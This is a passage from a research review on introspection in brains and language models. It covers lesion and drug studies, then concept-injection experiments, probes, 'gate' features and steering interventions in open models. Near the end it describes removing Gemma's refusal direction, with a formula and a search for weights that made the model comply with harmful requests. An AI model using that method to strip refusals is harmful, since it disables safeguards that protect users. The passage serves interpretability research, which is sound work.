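Here C is the rat's confidence that it chose correctly, τ (1.5 seconds) sets how soon the water tends to come, and κ is the rate at which the rat earns water over the session. A rat that earns a drop every 7.5 seconds on average should wait 2.7 seconds when it is 60% sure and 5.4 seconds when it is 90% sure. The rats' actual waiting times followed the model closely.

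Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes. The rats sorted odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but they now waited less after right choices and longer after wrong ones. A general loss of patience or motivation would have shortened both waits. The main analysis covers only four of the nine rats that had surgery, because the tubes for the drug were misplaced in the other five. The drug had no effect in the three rats whose tubes had missed the orbitofrontal cortex, and it reduced odour accuracy in the two whose tubes had reached both the orbitofrontal cortex and a neighbouring smell area.

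Monkeys seem to depend on different areas. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, found that macaques' judgements of their own memory did not depend on the orbitofrontal cortex. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, had macaques bet on whether they had recognized a picture correctly. Brain scans revealed two small prefrontal areas. According to Juntendo University's summary, one was active when the monkeys bet on older memories and the other when they bet on the last picture they had seen. Silencing either area made the monkeys' bets worse only for the kind of memory linked to that area, and they still recognized pictures as well as before.

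Blindsight is the most famous case of performance without self-knowledge. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can guess where an object is, or which way it is moving, far better than chance. *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness* (Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, 2007) reports that one such person, asked to bet on his guesses, often bet low on guesses that were right. This is weaker evidence than the lesion and drug studies, because the damage harms sight itself, so performance does not hold. Also, someone who says "I saw nothing" may only be setting a strict criterion for what counts as seeing.

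### What a dissociation can prove

In each of these studies except the blindsight case, an intervention impaired people's reports but not their performance on the task. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It doesn't prove that report and task use separate parts of the brain, because judging one's own answers may be more demanding than producing them. Suppose the task needs 50 units of some shared resource and the report needs 80. Damage that cuts the supply from 100 to 60 will impair the report and leave the task unaffected. Fleming and colleagues consider this possibility for their comparison of perception and memory, but think it unlikely because both tasks used the same kind of confidence rating.

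There is some reason to take the worry seriously, because a distraction can produce the same pattern as a lesion. In *Manipulation of working memory contents selectively impairs metacognitive sensitivity*, people had to hold something else in mind during a visual task. Their confidence became less informative about whether they were right, while their visual discrimination held up.

A double dissociation would rule out the shared-resource explanation. It requires a second kind of damage that harms the task but spares the report, and a single supply can't be both below the 50 that the task needs and above the 80 that the report needs. The brain studies only hint at this. Fleming and colleagues' temporal-lobe group recalled fewer words than healthy people on a standard memory test, yet judged their own recognition memory about as accurately. But these were different memory tests, and the group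 did not do significantly worse than anyone else on the recognition test.

Even a double dissociation doesn't establish that separate modules exist. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, damaged an artificial neural network that had learned to read words. Damage in one place mostly impaired its reading of abstract words, and severe damage in another mostly impaired its reading of concrete ones, although no part of the network was dedicated to either.

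Making self-reports more truthful doesn't require self-knowledge and performance to depend on separate modules. The bigger problem is that evidence that self-knowledge can get worse while performance holds doesn't show that it can also get better. Cutting the wire to a car's fuel gauge disables the gauge and leaves the engine running, but a better wire wouldn't necessarily make a working gauge more accurate.

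### Magnetic stimulation

Transcranial magnetic stimulation lets researchers disturb a small area of cortex in healthy people by holding a magnetic coil against the head. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied it to both sides of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the upper forehead, in 20 people. The participants then briefly saw a diamond and a square on a screen and judged which was on which side. Their accuracy stayed near 75%, but their reports of how clearly they had seen the shapes were less closely related to whether they had answered correctly than after fake stimulation.

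*Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2017) reports two failed attempts to repeat the result. The control group received real pulses to the top of the head, because prefrontal pulses can make the face twitch, so people can easily tell them from fake ones. In the first experiment, with 53 of 90 recruits analysed, meta-d' − d' rose by 0.06 after prefrontal stimulation relative to the control group, whereas Rounis and colleagues had found a fall of about 0.4. In the second, with 17 usable participants out of 27, it rose by 0.07.

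Bor and colleagues suspect that extreme scores explain the original finding. The z in these measures changes quickly near the ends of the scale, from 1.64 at 95% to 2.33 at 99%, so a few answers can change a person's score substantially. They counted 13 of the original 20 participants with at least one block of trials in which the hit or false-alarm rate was above 95% or below 5%. Bor and colleagues had excluded such people from their own analysis. When they included these people, the prefrontal and control groups differed significantly, but mainly because the control group's score had gone up.

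The second experiment also gives an idea of how noisy these scores are in one person. Seven of the 17 participants' scores changed by about 0.4 or more after prefrontal stimulation, three for the worse and four for the better. Six of those seven also changed by more than 0.4 after stimulation of the control site. A before-and-after difference in one person, with 300 trials on each side, is therefore very weak evidence that stimulation had an effect.

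Some of the original team criticized the replication, and Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) rejected the criticisms in *Response to Ruby et al*. *DLPFC PPC cTBS effects on metacognitive awareness* (2023) reports another failure to reproduce the effect with ordinary figures, but does not treat this as conclusive. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* reports a positive result for judgements about faces. The safest reading is that stimulating this area has little or no effect on self-knowledge. This does not undermine the lesion studies, because surgery does far more to the brain than a brief series of pulses.

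Shekhar (2021), in *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition*, timed the pulses to arrive while people were forming their confidence, between 250 and 450 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The 18 people in the analysis judged which way a striped patch tilted and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Dorsolateral stimulation lowered average confidence by 0.09 points compared with a control site without changing accuracy, which is a change in criterion. Anterior prefrontal stimulation had no overall effect on metacognitive efficiency. But when Shekhar split each block of 40 trials in two, efficiency rose by 0.22 from the first half to the second with anterior stimulation and fell by 0.06 with control stimulation. Shekhar compared the halves because earlier studies with longer-lasting stimulation had found improvements. Still, the split came after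 the main test had found no effect, and the p-value of 0.028 was not very low. Timing may well matter, since Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, found that it does in monkeys.

### Where confidence comes from

Whether self-knowledge can change without a change in performance depends on how the brain produces confidence. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) contrasts first-order and second-order models. In a first-order model, choice and confidence come from the same evidence. The ideal observer described earlier is an example, since a single number determines both its answer and its confidence. Such an observer can never conclude that it has just made a mistake, because if the evidence had favored the other answer, it would have chosen that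 answer.

In a second-order model, confidence is based on the choice and a separate sample of evidence. Suppose the evidence averages −1 when A is correct and +1 when B is correct, with a standard deviation of 1. The process that chooses receives +0.3 and picks B. In a first-order model, confidence based on this sample would be 65%. In a second-order model, a separate monitoring process with independent noise might receive −1.2, along with the choice of B. Together, these imply only a 32% chance that B is right, so the monitoring process should report a probable error.

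If a strict first-order model were true, no intervention could make confidence more or less informative without also changing the evidence behind the choice. The lesion and inactivation studies count against that strict version. They don't require a fully separate monitor, though. In Shekhar's model there is one sensory signal, which determines the choice directly, and a copy of it that picks up extra noise on the way to the confidence rating:

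confidence signal = sensory signal + metacognitive noise

The more noise there is, the less informative confidence becomes, but the choice stays the same. Lak and colleagues favour a related idea, that the brain probably computes choice and confidence together and then relays the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. On that view, their rats still had the confidence information but could no longer use it to decide how long to wait.

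This also suggests that a report drawing only on a copy of the evidence behind the choice can improve only where it is losing some of that evidence. Healthy people in Fleming and colleagues' study had an efficiency of 0.88 on the dots task, not significantly below the ideal of 1, so a treatment had little to recover. Language models may have more room to improve, since Servajean and Servajean measured lower ratios and Rubin and colleagues' early checkpoint left information unused.

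### Attempts to improve self-knowledge

The best result so far came from propranolol, a blood-pressure drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in arousal. In *Noradrenaline blockade specifically enhances metacognitive performance*, Hauser, Allen and colleagues (2017) gave the drug to 20 people. Another 20 took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, and 20 took a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. Everyone judged whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right and rated their confidence.

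Type-2 AUROC was 1.26 standard deviations higher in the propranolol group than in the placebo group, a large effect. Neither task sensitivity nor the strength of motion that people needed differed significantly, so the drug didn't appear to affect their perception. The propranolol group were less confident when they were wrong and about as confident when they were right. This is a selective gain, as defined earlier. Hauser and colleagues suggest that a burst of noradrenaline after a mistake may wipe out information that people could have used to notice it. The comparison with amisulpride was less clear (p = 0.051), which leaves some doubt about whether the benefit is specific to noradrenaline.

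Ershadmanesh, Rajabi and colleagues (2025), in *Noradrenergic and Dopaminergic modulation of meta-cognition and meta-control*, set out partly to replicate this. Thirty people came in on three days and took the same dose of propranolol on one, a dopamine-raising drug on another and a placebo on another. This design is stronger because it compares people with themselves. Performance again stayed the same, but metacognitive efficiency appeared to fall under propranolol. The estimated probability of a decrease was 81%.

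That is odds of about four to one, which is only suggestive. Ershadmanesh and colleagues also report much stronger-looking results, including lower estimates for all 30 participants, but their model pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, so these are not 30 independent pieces of evidence. The new study also differed from the original. Participants judged the number of dots instead of their motion, and they did so after another task that took well over an hour, by which time the drug may have been acting differently. The clearest case of a selective improvement in people has therefore not been reproduced in the one close attempt to repeat it, though the new study doesn't show that propranolol harms self-knowledge. *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress* reports that raising the stress hormone cortisol makes self-knowledge worse,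 so the brain's chemistry probably does matter in some way.

In *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) gave 29 people feedback on their confidence ratings over eight sessions of a perception task, while 32 others received feedback only on their answers. The confidence group's metacognitive efficiency improved, and the improvement carried over to a memory task they had not trained on. This seems close to what researchers hope to achieve by fine-tuning a language model on its own errors.

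Rouy and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, found two problems with the experiment. The first session, used as the baseline, offered no reward for good confidence ratings, so people may simply have tried harder once the rewards began. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match the way the rewards worked, so people could have gained by learning the scoring rule. When Rouy and colleagues rewarded every session and corrected the instructions, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect. Similarly, a language model may have the information from the start and learn in training only which kind of answer earns the reward.

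Cortese and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, manipulated confidence more directly. They trained a classifier to recognize patterns of brain activity that went with high or low confidence, then rewarded participants in a scanner for producing one pattern or the other. Participants' confidence shifted in the trained direction while their accuracy stayed the same. This doesn't show a gain in self-knowledge, however, because a general rise or fall in confidence is a change in criterion.

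### How people explain their own behaviour

*Functional Cognitive Disorder and Post-Concussion Memory Symptoms* notes that a person can have well-founded confidence in their answers on a particular task and still hold badly distorted beliefs about their memory. People's explanations of why they did something can be even less reliable.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, so position influenced their choices. But they explained those choices by the quality of the knit or the fabric. None mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost all denied that it had affected them.

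Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour by applying common beliefs about cause and effect. Their evidence is that outsiders, given only a description of a situation, tend to predict the same reasons that the people involved give. Such an explanation can be correct, since these common beliefs often are. But a correct explanation isn't evidence of introspection if an outsider could have given it equally well.

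Experiments on split-brain patients, whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, make the mechanism easier to see. Gazzaniga and LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to one man's left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snow scene to his right. His left hand, which his right hemisphere controlled, pointed to a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The real reason was the snow scene, but his left hemisphere had no access to it and supplied a plausible reason without apparent hesitation.

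### What carries over to language models

The anatomy does not carry over to transformers, which have no known counterpart of the anterior prefrontal or orbitofrontal cortex and nothing that corresponds to noradrenaline. Lindsey's injections worked best in a layer two thirds of the way through Claude, but that layer's late position does not make it a prefrontal cortex. Researchers have to study the network itself to find out whether it contains a part whose removal would leave its ability in chemistry intact but ruin its judgement of that ability, because results from seven surgical patients cannot show this.

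The logic of dissociation applies to language models too, because it doesn't depend on what the system is made of. If removing some attention heads stops a model from detecting injections but leaves its other abilities intact, that is a single dissociation. It is open to the same objection, that detection may just be harder than the tasks the model can still do.

Magnetic stimulation studies also suggest precautions for experiments on models. Stimulating the top of the head as a control corresponds to adding a random vector of the same length as the steering vector, which shows whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Extreme response rates are as much of a problem for models as for people. Gemini 3 Flash said it knew the answer to 97% of the questions it got right, which is beyond the limit at which Bor and colleagues excluded participants. Lindsey's experiment had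 no false alarms in 100 sham trials, so d' is undefined without a correction, which researchers should choose before they see the results.

In other ways, models are much easier to study. A researcher can ask the same network the same question with an intervention on and then off, without practice, fatigue or expectation affecting the second answer, and can then restore the original weights exactly. Neuroscientists can't do this with a person. But thousands of trials on one network, like thousands of trials on one rat, are still evidence about only one subject.

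The findings on invented reasons probably apply even more strongly to language models than to people. A model learns from an enormous amount of text in which people explain their choices, so it can easily pick up the common beliefs that Nisbett and Wilson describe. It can then give a sensible reason for an answer without using any information about how it produced the answer. Their comparison with outsiders is therefore a good test for models too. If a second model that sees only the question and the answer can explain the choice just as accurately, the first model's explanation is not evidence of introspection.

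## Where the signal is lost between activations and answer

A model can give a wrong report about itself because it lacks the relevant information, or because it has the information but its answer doesn't reflect it. An intervention is more likely to leave the model's capabilities unchanged in the second case, because it only has to get existing information into the answer, not create it. Several research groups have looked for the second case by altering a model's activations, checking whether they can still detect the change in later layers, and asking the model about it.

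### Eight open models that missed a change

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. While a model read an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara altered its activations at layer 16, for example by scaling them, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run.

The largest test covered 11,216 pairs of runs from two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their answers separated altered from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing, and an equivalence test put any advantage over guessing below 0.0015. Qwen almost always answered that nothing had changed, while Mistral almost always answered that something had. The evidence on the other six models is more limited. A test of all eight found performance exactly at chance overall, but it had only 508 usable pairs,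 and estimates of d' for individual models ranged from −0.43 to +0.53.

Ferrara then trained probes on activations from Qwen and Mistral. At layer 16, the probes distinguished altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, where chance is 50%. At layers 20 and 24, they made no errors on 48 held-out examples from either model. The alteration was therefore easier to detect in later layers, even though the models' answers stayed at chance.

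Some of the information did reach Qwen's output, in its confidence. When Ferrara asked how sure it was that nothing had changed, its confidence averaged 86% on sham runs and 62% on altered ones, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. None of the other models showed this difference as clearly. In signal detection terms, Qwen had some sensitivity to the alteration, but its criterion for saying "yes" was so strict that it never did. The alteration may instead have made Qwen less certain about everything, as *Introspection or entropy* argues injections do.

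To check the test, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen with a LoRA adapter to report alterations. On directions absent from its training, the copy classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. The test can therefore detect accurate reports. The result doesn't show that the original Qwen had a hidden ability to introspect, because the adapter could have created the link between activations and answer.

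### A "yes" that fades in the last layers

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a signal inside a model that barely showed in its answers. They added a concept vector at layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while it processed a first message and a fixed reply. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. A transformer stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. The text contained no clue to the injection, so the model had to use these stored results to answer correctly.

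The probability that the model's next word would be "yes" averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference too small to notice in conversation. In the layers before the output, the logit lens showed the probability of "yes" starting to rise at about layer 48. The gap between injected and clean runs peaked near layer 60, then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

This suggests that the final layers suppress a correct report, but the logit lens can be misleading. vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier blog post on the same experiment, shows that the probability of "yes" also rises somewhat in the later layers when there is no injection. A high probability of "yes" at layer 60 is therefore evidence of detection only if it is higher than in runs without an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also did not test whether blocking the final layers'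 influence would restore the report.

Changing the prompt did restore it. Adding a document that explained how a transformer can access its earlier internal states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper raised the average probability of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without an injection, the probability rose only to 0.8%. In vgel.me's example, which used the concept "cat", the document raised the probability after an injection from 0.5% to 53%. Adding a false statement about where the injection had taken place reduced this to 22%, and replacing the document with filler text of the same length reduced it to 4%.

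It is tempting to conclude that the document taught the model how to introspect, but other prompts count against this:

- A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" gave 68% accuracy with no document and 84% with filler text, where 50% is chance. The accurate question gave 70% with the explanatory document.
- A false claim that researchers had fine-tuned the model's weights gave 84% with the same document, so the model wasn't identifying what had been done to it.
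- In Llama-3.3-70B, the document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that mentioning manipulation of a model's internals may trigger a denial it learned in training, and that vaguer wording avoids this. Part of the rise in "yes" answers may also be a general effect of injection, which made "yes" up to 26 percentage points more likely on questions that confused the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, but barely changed its answers to factual questions with clear answers. Still, a new prompt made a correct "yes" over a hundred times more likely without changing the weights, so the original weights must already have supported much of what the model needed to answer correctly.

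### How an injection lifts the default "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar and colleagues, gives the most detailed account of the path from injection to answer. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B at layer 37 of 62. The model reported an injection on about 38% of trials, but the rate for individual concepts ranged from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "silk".

Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one MLP at a time with that MLP's average output from runs without an injection. Detection fell most when they did this at layer 45, from 39.0% to 24.2%. The layer 45 MLP was also the only component whose output clearly made the model more likely to report an injection when copied from a run with an injection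 into a run without one. Removing the attention step from any single layer made little difference.

To look inside the MLPs, they used transcoders, which are trained substitutes that break an MLP's output into contributions from many separate features. They identified a path with four steps:

1. The injection changes the residual stream at layer 37.
2. From layer 38 onwards, features they call evidence carriers respond. Each becomes more active as the residual stream moves further in one particular direction. Some fit the concept, such as a geology feature for "granite", while others are general, such as features for interjections.
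3. The evidence carriers suppress gate features, which lie mostly in layers 45 to 61. Without an injection, the gate features are active and push the answer towards "No". On ordinary text, the most important one is active just before an emphatic "no".
4. With the gate features suppressed, the push towards "No" weakens and the model can report the injection.

The circuit needs two stages because an injection can point in any direction, while a single feature responds to movement in only one. A simplified case with one line of movement shows how they work together. Let x be how far the injection moves the residual stream along the line, in either direction. One carrier has activity max(0, x) and another has activity max(0, −x). If both suppress the gate with weight w, then

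gate = max(0, b − w·max(0, x) − w·max(0, −x)) = max(0, b − w·|x|)

where b is the gate's activity without an injection. The gate is most active at x = 0 and falls on both sides, which is the inverted V that Macar and colleagues measured in the most important gate.

The model's answers are consistent with this. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model detected well, subtracted one concept's vector from the other's, and injected both the difference and its negative. The model detected both injections for 23.3% of the pairs. If detection depended on a single direction that made the model say "yes", it could never detect both.

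To test whether the gates affect the answer, Macar and colleagues reset gate features in injected runs to their values without an injection, which in effect switches the gates back on. Resetting the top 200 reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying gate values from injected runs into clean ones made the model claim an injection on up to 25.1% of trials that had none. Resetting the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" did almost nothing, so detection in this model works mainly by suppressing the features that favour "No".

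The evidence carriers are far more numerous, and no small group of them is essential. Resetting about 441,000 of them lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. It also roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate for the six concepts that Macar and colleagues examined, including "monuments", which the model never detected. The carriers suppressed the gate in that case too, but apparently not enough to change the answer, so a signal can reach the gate even when the model misses the injection.

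Weakening the gates can produce more reports, but the gates also prevent false alarms. An intervention that lowers them whether or not there was an injection changes the criterion but not sensitivity. A useful intervention has to strengthen the link between the evidence and the gates, or lower the gates just enough for weak evidence to affect the answer. This seems possible, since Macar and colleagues raised detection substantially by removing the refusal direction or adding a trained vector.

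The base version of Gemma, which has no assistant training, reported an injection on 42.3% of sham trials and about as often on injected ones. No single layer mattered in this version, and the gates' inverted V was much weaker. OLMo could tell the two kinds of trial apart only after direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. This complicates the idea that later training only hides an ability the base model already had, because in these models that training seems to have produced both the default "No" and a reliable way to override it.

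### Attention heads that decide whether and where

Zou and colleagues also found a gate, but in attention heads. In the ten-position task described earlier, what they call gate heads influence whether a model reports a change, and one or two router heads help select the position.

Gemma 3 12B answered "none" on 23.8% of injected trials. When Zou and colleagues replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a clean run, that share rose to 80.7%. When they instead copied the gate heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean one, the share of trials on which the model named a position rose from 12.2% to 62.6%. The effects in Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were in the same direction.

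To separate the two groups, Zou and colleagues took the gate heads' outputs from a run with one position altered and the router heads' outputs from a run with a different position altered. They then put both into a clean run. The three models named the router heads' position on 38 to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position on 3 to 5%. When the gate heads kept their clean values, adding router-head outputs from an injected run rarely produced a report. In injected runs with the gate heads held at their clean values, the models still answered "none" on 54 to 76% of trials. Information about the position can therefore reach the last token, where the model forms its answer, without appearing in the answer.

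In both studies, a model gives a negative answer by default unless something overrides it, but the results differ on where the override happens. Macar and colleagues found no attention head that mattered much on its own. The results probably differ because the tasks did. Macar and colleagues added the vector while the model was answering, so the MLPs at the last token received it directly. Zou and colleagues altered only an earlier token, so attention had to carry the effect forward. Their gate heads may work more like the evidence carriers, by bringing in the evidence that overrides a default "none". Nobody has yet looked for both sets of components in one model on one task.

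### Why detecting and naming use different layers

Naming an injected concept can be easy in the late layers, because a "bread" vector there pushes the output directly towards the word "bread". Detecting the injection takes more processing, because the layers after it have to register that something doesn't fit and use this to produce a "yes" answer. An injection near the end leaves few layers to do that.

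Macar and colleagues saw this pattern when they varied the layer of Gemma where they injected a concept. The model detected injections best in the middle layers. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought and let it fill in the concept. It named the concept more often as they moved the injection towards the late layers. Switching the gates back on cut detection by about three quarters but naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Resetting the evidence carriers reduced naming further, to 38.3%, so the two abilities seem to share some early processing.

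The separation between detection and identification is clearer in some models than in others. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked Qwen-32B to pick the injected concept from a list of nine and read its choice just before the last layers. With the best prompt, the choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread". Detection and identification were correlated across 24 prompts (r = 0.68), which suggests some common basis, but there was no significant correlation in the two larger models they tested.

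### What a readable signal proves

The largest gap between a probe's accuracy and a model's is the one described earlier, in OLMo 3 32B. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, Rubin and colleagues' probe found the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were still at chance. The model seems to have had the information from early on and learned to report it only later.

But the probe also found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time at step 0, before training began. Rubin and colleagues then tested three networks with random weights, without giving them a question. A probe placed just after the list of sentences was right 31.5% of the time, and one placed 256 tokens later was right 21.5% of the time. A random network has no self-knowledge, but the location is still readable because attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, which leaves a trace of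 the disturbance there. When Rubin and colleagues blocked attention from the altered sentence, the trace disappeared completely.

A signal can therefore be easy to read from one direction in the residual stream without affecting the model's answer, because no later layer may use it. A probe may also depend on details of the text. In the random networks, probes scored 21 to 29% on new numbered sentences but fell to chance when Rubin and colleagues removed the numbering, which also shortened the text.

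The same caution applies to Ferrara's probes, because scaling a model's activations can leave an obvious trace, and a probe detecting that trace is weak evidence of hidden self-knowledge. Stronger evidence comes from changing the internal signal and checking whether the model's report changes with it, as in the experiments on gates and router heads.

When a probe can read information from a model's activations that the model's answer lacks, it shows where an intervention to raise introspective accuracy could find that information. The probe's accuracy is a rough minimum for how accurate the resulting report could be, since a more complex rule might extract more information.

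### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | Change to activations | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara | Eight open models, 0.5 to 15 billion parameters | Masking, scaling or replacement, mainly at layer 16 | Did anything change? | Chance |
| *Latent Introspection* | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Concept vector, removed before the question | Was a thought injected? | "Yes" 0.3% or 39.9% likely, depending on the prompt |
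| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, fully trained | Concept vector at layer 37 | Was a thought injected? | About 38% detected, no false alarms |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, base | Concept vector at layer 37 | Was a thought injected? | About 40% "yes", but 42.3% false alarms |
| Zou and colleagues | Three models, 4 to 12 billion parameters | Concept vector on one token, layers 0 to 3 | Which of ten positions, or none? | 44 to 66% correct on injected trials |
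| Rubin and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B, base | Concept or random vector on one sentence, layer 0 | Which of nine sentences? | 89.6% correct |

The disagreement seems to come more from differences between the tests than from model size. Llama-3.1-8B performed at chance in Ferrara's test, but in Zou and colleagues' test it named the right position on 44% of injected trials, where guessing would give about 10%. Larger models may still do better within a single test. For example, Qwen3-235B detected more injections than Gemma 3 27B.

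One difference is how the researchers altered the activations. Zou and colleagues added the concepts that each model located best, and when they replaced these with random directions of the same length, accuracy fell to between 0 and 7%. Ferrara altered activations without adding a concept. GLM-4-9B reported a change on about 5% of sham runs and 7% of altered runs, but on 38% of runs with a random direction. Ferrara interprets the higher rate as a response to general disturbance, but without control questions it could also be a bias towards "yes". Either way, the model's answers depended on its activations, but not on the alteration Ferrara was testing.

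The required answer format may also have hidden some ability. Ferrara told the models to reply only with a JSON object, which is a rigid format. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid format, detection fell in Gemma 3 27B but not in the much larger Qwen3-235B. Ferrara's null result is precise for the two models with thousands of trials, but it covers only one way of asking about a narrow set of alterations.

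The results for base models are easier to reconcile because the tasks differed. OLMo's base version could choose the right sentence among nine, which only requires finding the one that stands out. Gemma's base version could not tell whether an injection had taken place, which requires judging a single state with nothing to compare it to. It said "yes" about equally often with and without an injection, so a readiness to say "yes" does not fully explain its failure.

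The same model can look good or bad at introspection depending on the layer chosen for the injection. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, OLMo's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%, although a probe could still find the sentence 83.1% of the time. In their study and in Zou and colleagues' study, early injections were best for locating a change, while middle layers were best for yes-or-no detection in Gemma. A failure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't report a change at all.

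Injection strengths are hard to compare across studies because the units differ. A strength of 4 means four times the length of a typical activation for Rubin and colleagues, but four times the original concept vector for Macar and colleagues. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a strength of 20 on another scale. Rubin and colleagues estimate that the injections behind Hahami and colleagues' 88% localization result were about twice as long as a typical activation. Nothing in a model's normal operation resembles disturbances this large, so even 89.6% accuracy at finding them is weak evidence of how well a model can report on its ordinary processing.

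## Steering a model toward more accurate self-reports

If a learned tendency to answer "no" hides information that a model already has, weakening that tendency should make its self-reports more accurate. Macar and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 27B by removing a direction from its activations and, separately, by adding a vector they had trained. Each change made the model report far more of the injected concepts. It is less clear that either change made the model better at telling its own states apart, and the trained vector made some of its other self-reports worse.

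### Removing the refusal direction

Assistant training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and often to deny having thoughts or feelings. Macar and colleagues suspected that this training also leads a model to deny injections it could have reported. They therefore removed the refusal direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful instructions and on harmless ones:

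h ← h − w · (h · r) · r

Here h is the residual stream at a layer, r is that layer's refusal direction scaled to length one, and w sets how much of h's component along r is removed. A 500-round search tried to find weights that made Gemma comply with harmful requests while still writing coherently.

The modified model detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. It detected and correctly named the concept on 24.1% of injected trials, up from 4.6%. The share of detected injections that it named correctly did not improve (43% before, 38% after). These injections were half as strong as those in the circuit experiments, because the modified model became incoherent at higher strengths.

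Macar and colleagues repeated the test on four other open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The gap between hits and false alarms widened in all of them, while removing a random direction of the same size mostly did not widen it. OLMo had the smallest gain, 14.6 percentage points, but that was its best result from many combinations of layer and strength. At the strength used for Gemma, OLMo's average gain was negligible. Each combination had only ten sham trials, too few to measure false alarms well.

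### Better detection or more "yes" answers?

The extra false alarms show that Gemma became readier to say "yes". Its sensitivity may have risen too, and d' can test this by combining the two rates. After the removal,

d' = z(0.638) − z(0.073) = 0.353 + 1.454 = 1.81

Before the removal there were no false alarms, and z(0) is infinite. A common correction counts zero false alarms as half of one, which makes the result depend on the number of sham trials. Macar and colleagues do not state that number. They usually ran 100 injected trials per concept, but the number of sham trials cannot also be exactly 100, because 100 trials cannot produce a rate of 7.3%. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed number.

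| Assumed sham trials | Corrected false-alarm rate | d' before removal | False alarms to expect afterwards if only readiness changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.34 | 16.2% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1.85 | 6.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.01% | 2.48 | 1.7% |

The last column gives the false-alarm rate expected if the model had kept its earlier d' and only become more willing to say "yes", enough to catch 63.8% of injections. The actual rate was 7.3%, so sensitivity rose if there were 100 sham trials, barely changed if there were 500, and fell if there were 5,000. Sensitivity would be unchanged if the original model's false-alarm rate was about 0.12%, or one in roughly 860 trials.

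Under any of these assumptions, the criterion fell from at least 1.9 standard deviations to 0.55, measured from the neutral point halfway between the two distributions. The safest conclusion is that removing the refusal direction greatly lowered Gemma's threshold for reporting an injection, and may or may not have made it better at detecting one.

This calculation assumes that the evidence on sham and injected trials follows normal distributions of equal width. Injected trials probably vary more, since at the higher strength the original Gemma detected 55 of the 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 never. If they do, a looser criterion would by itself lower the measured d', and an unchanged d' would hint at a real gain. The false-report rate of zero also holds only for prompts that label the trial with a number from 1 to 10. Macar and colleagues found that some other numbers reliably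 produce false reports. "Trial 30", for example, makes Gemma claim to detect a thought about apples.

An AUROC computed from how strongly the model prefers "yes" to "no" on each trial would avoid the problem of zero false alarms. The modified model would also need to pass the affirmative-bias control.

The modified model detects about six times as many injections as the unmodified model, but if half of all trials contain an injection, about one in ten of its "yes" answers is false.

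### A trained bias vector

The second intervention produced larger gains with no false alarms. Macar and colleagues added a bias vector, which is a steering vector applied whatever the input, to the output of a single MLP in Gemma. They trained only the vector's 5,376 numbers.

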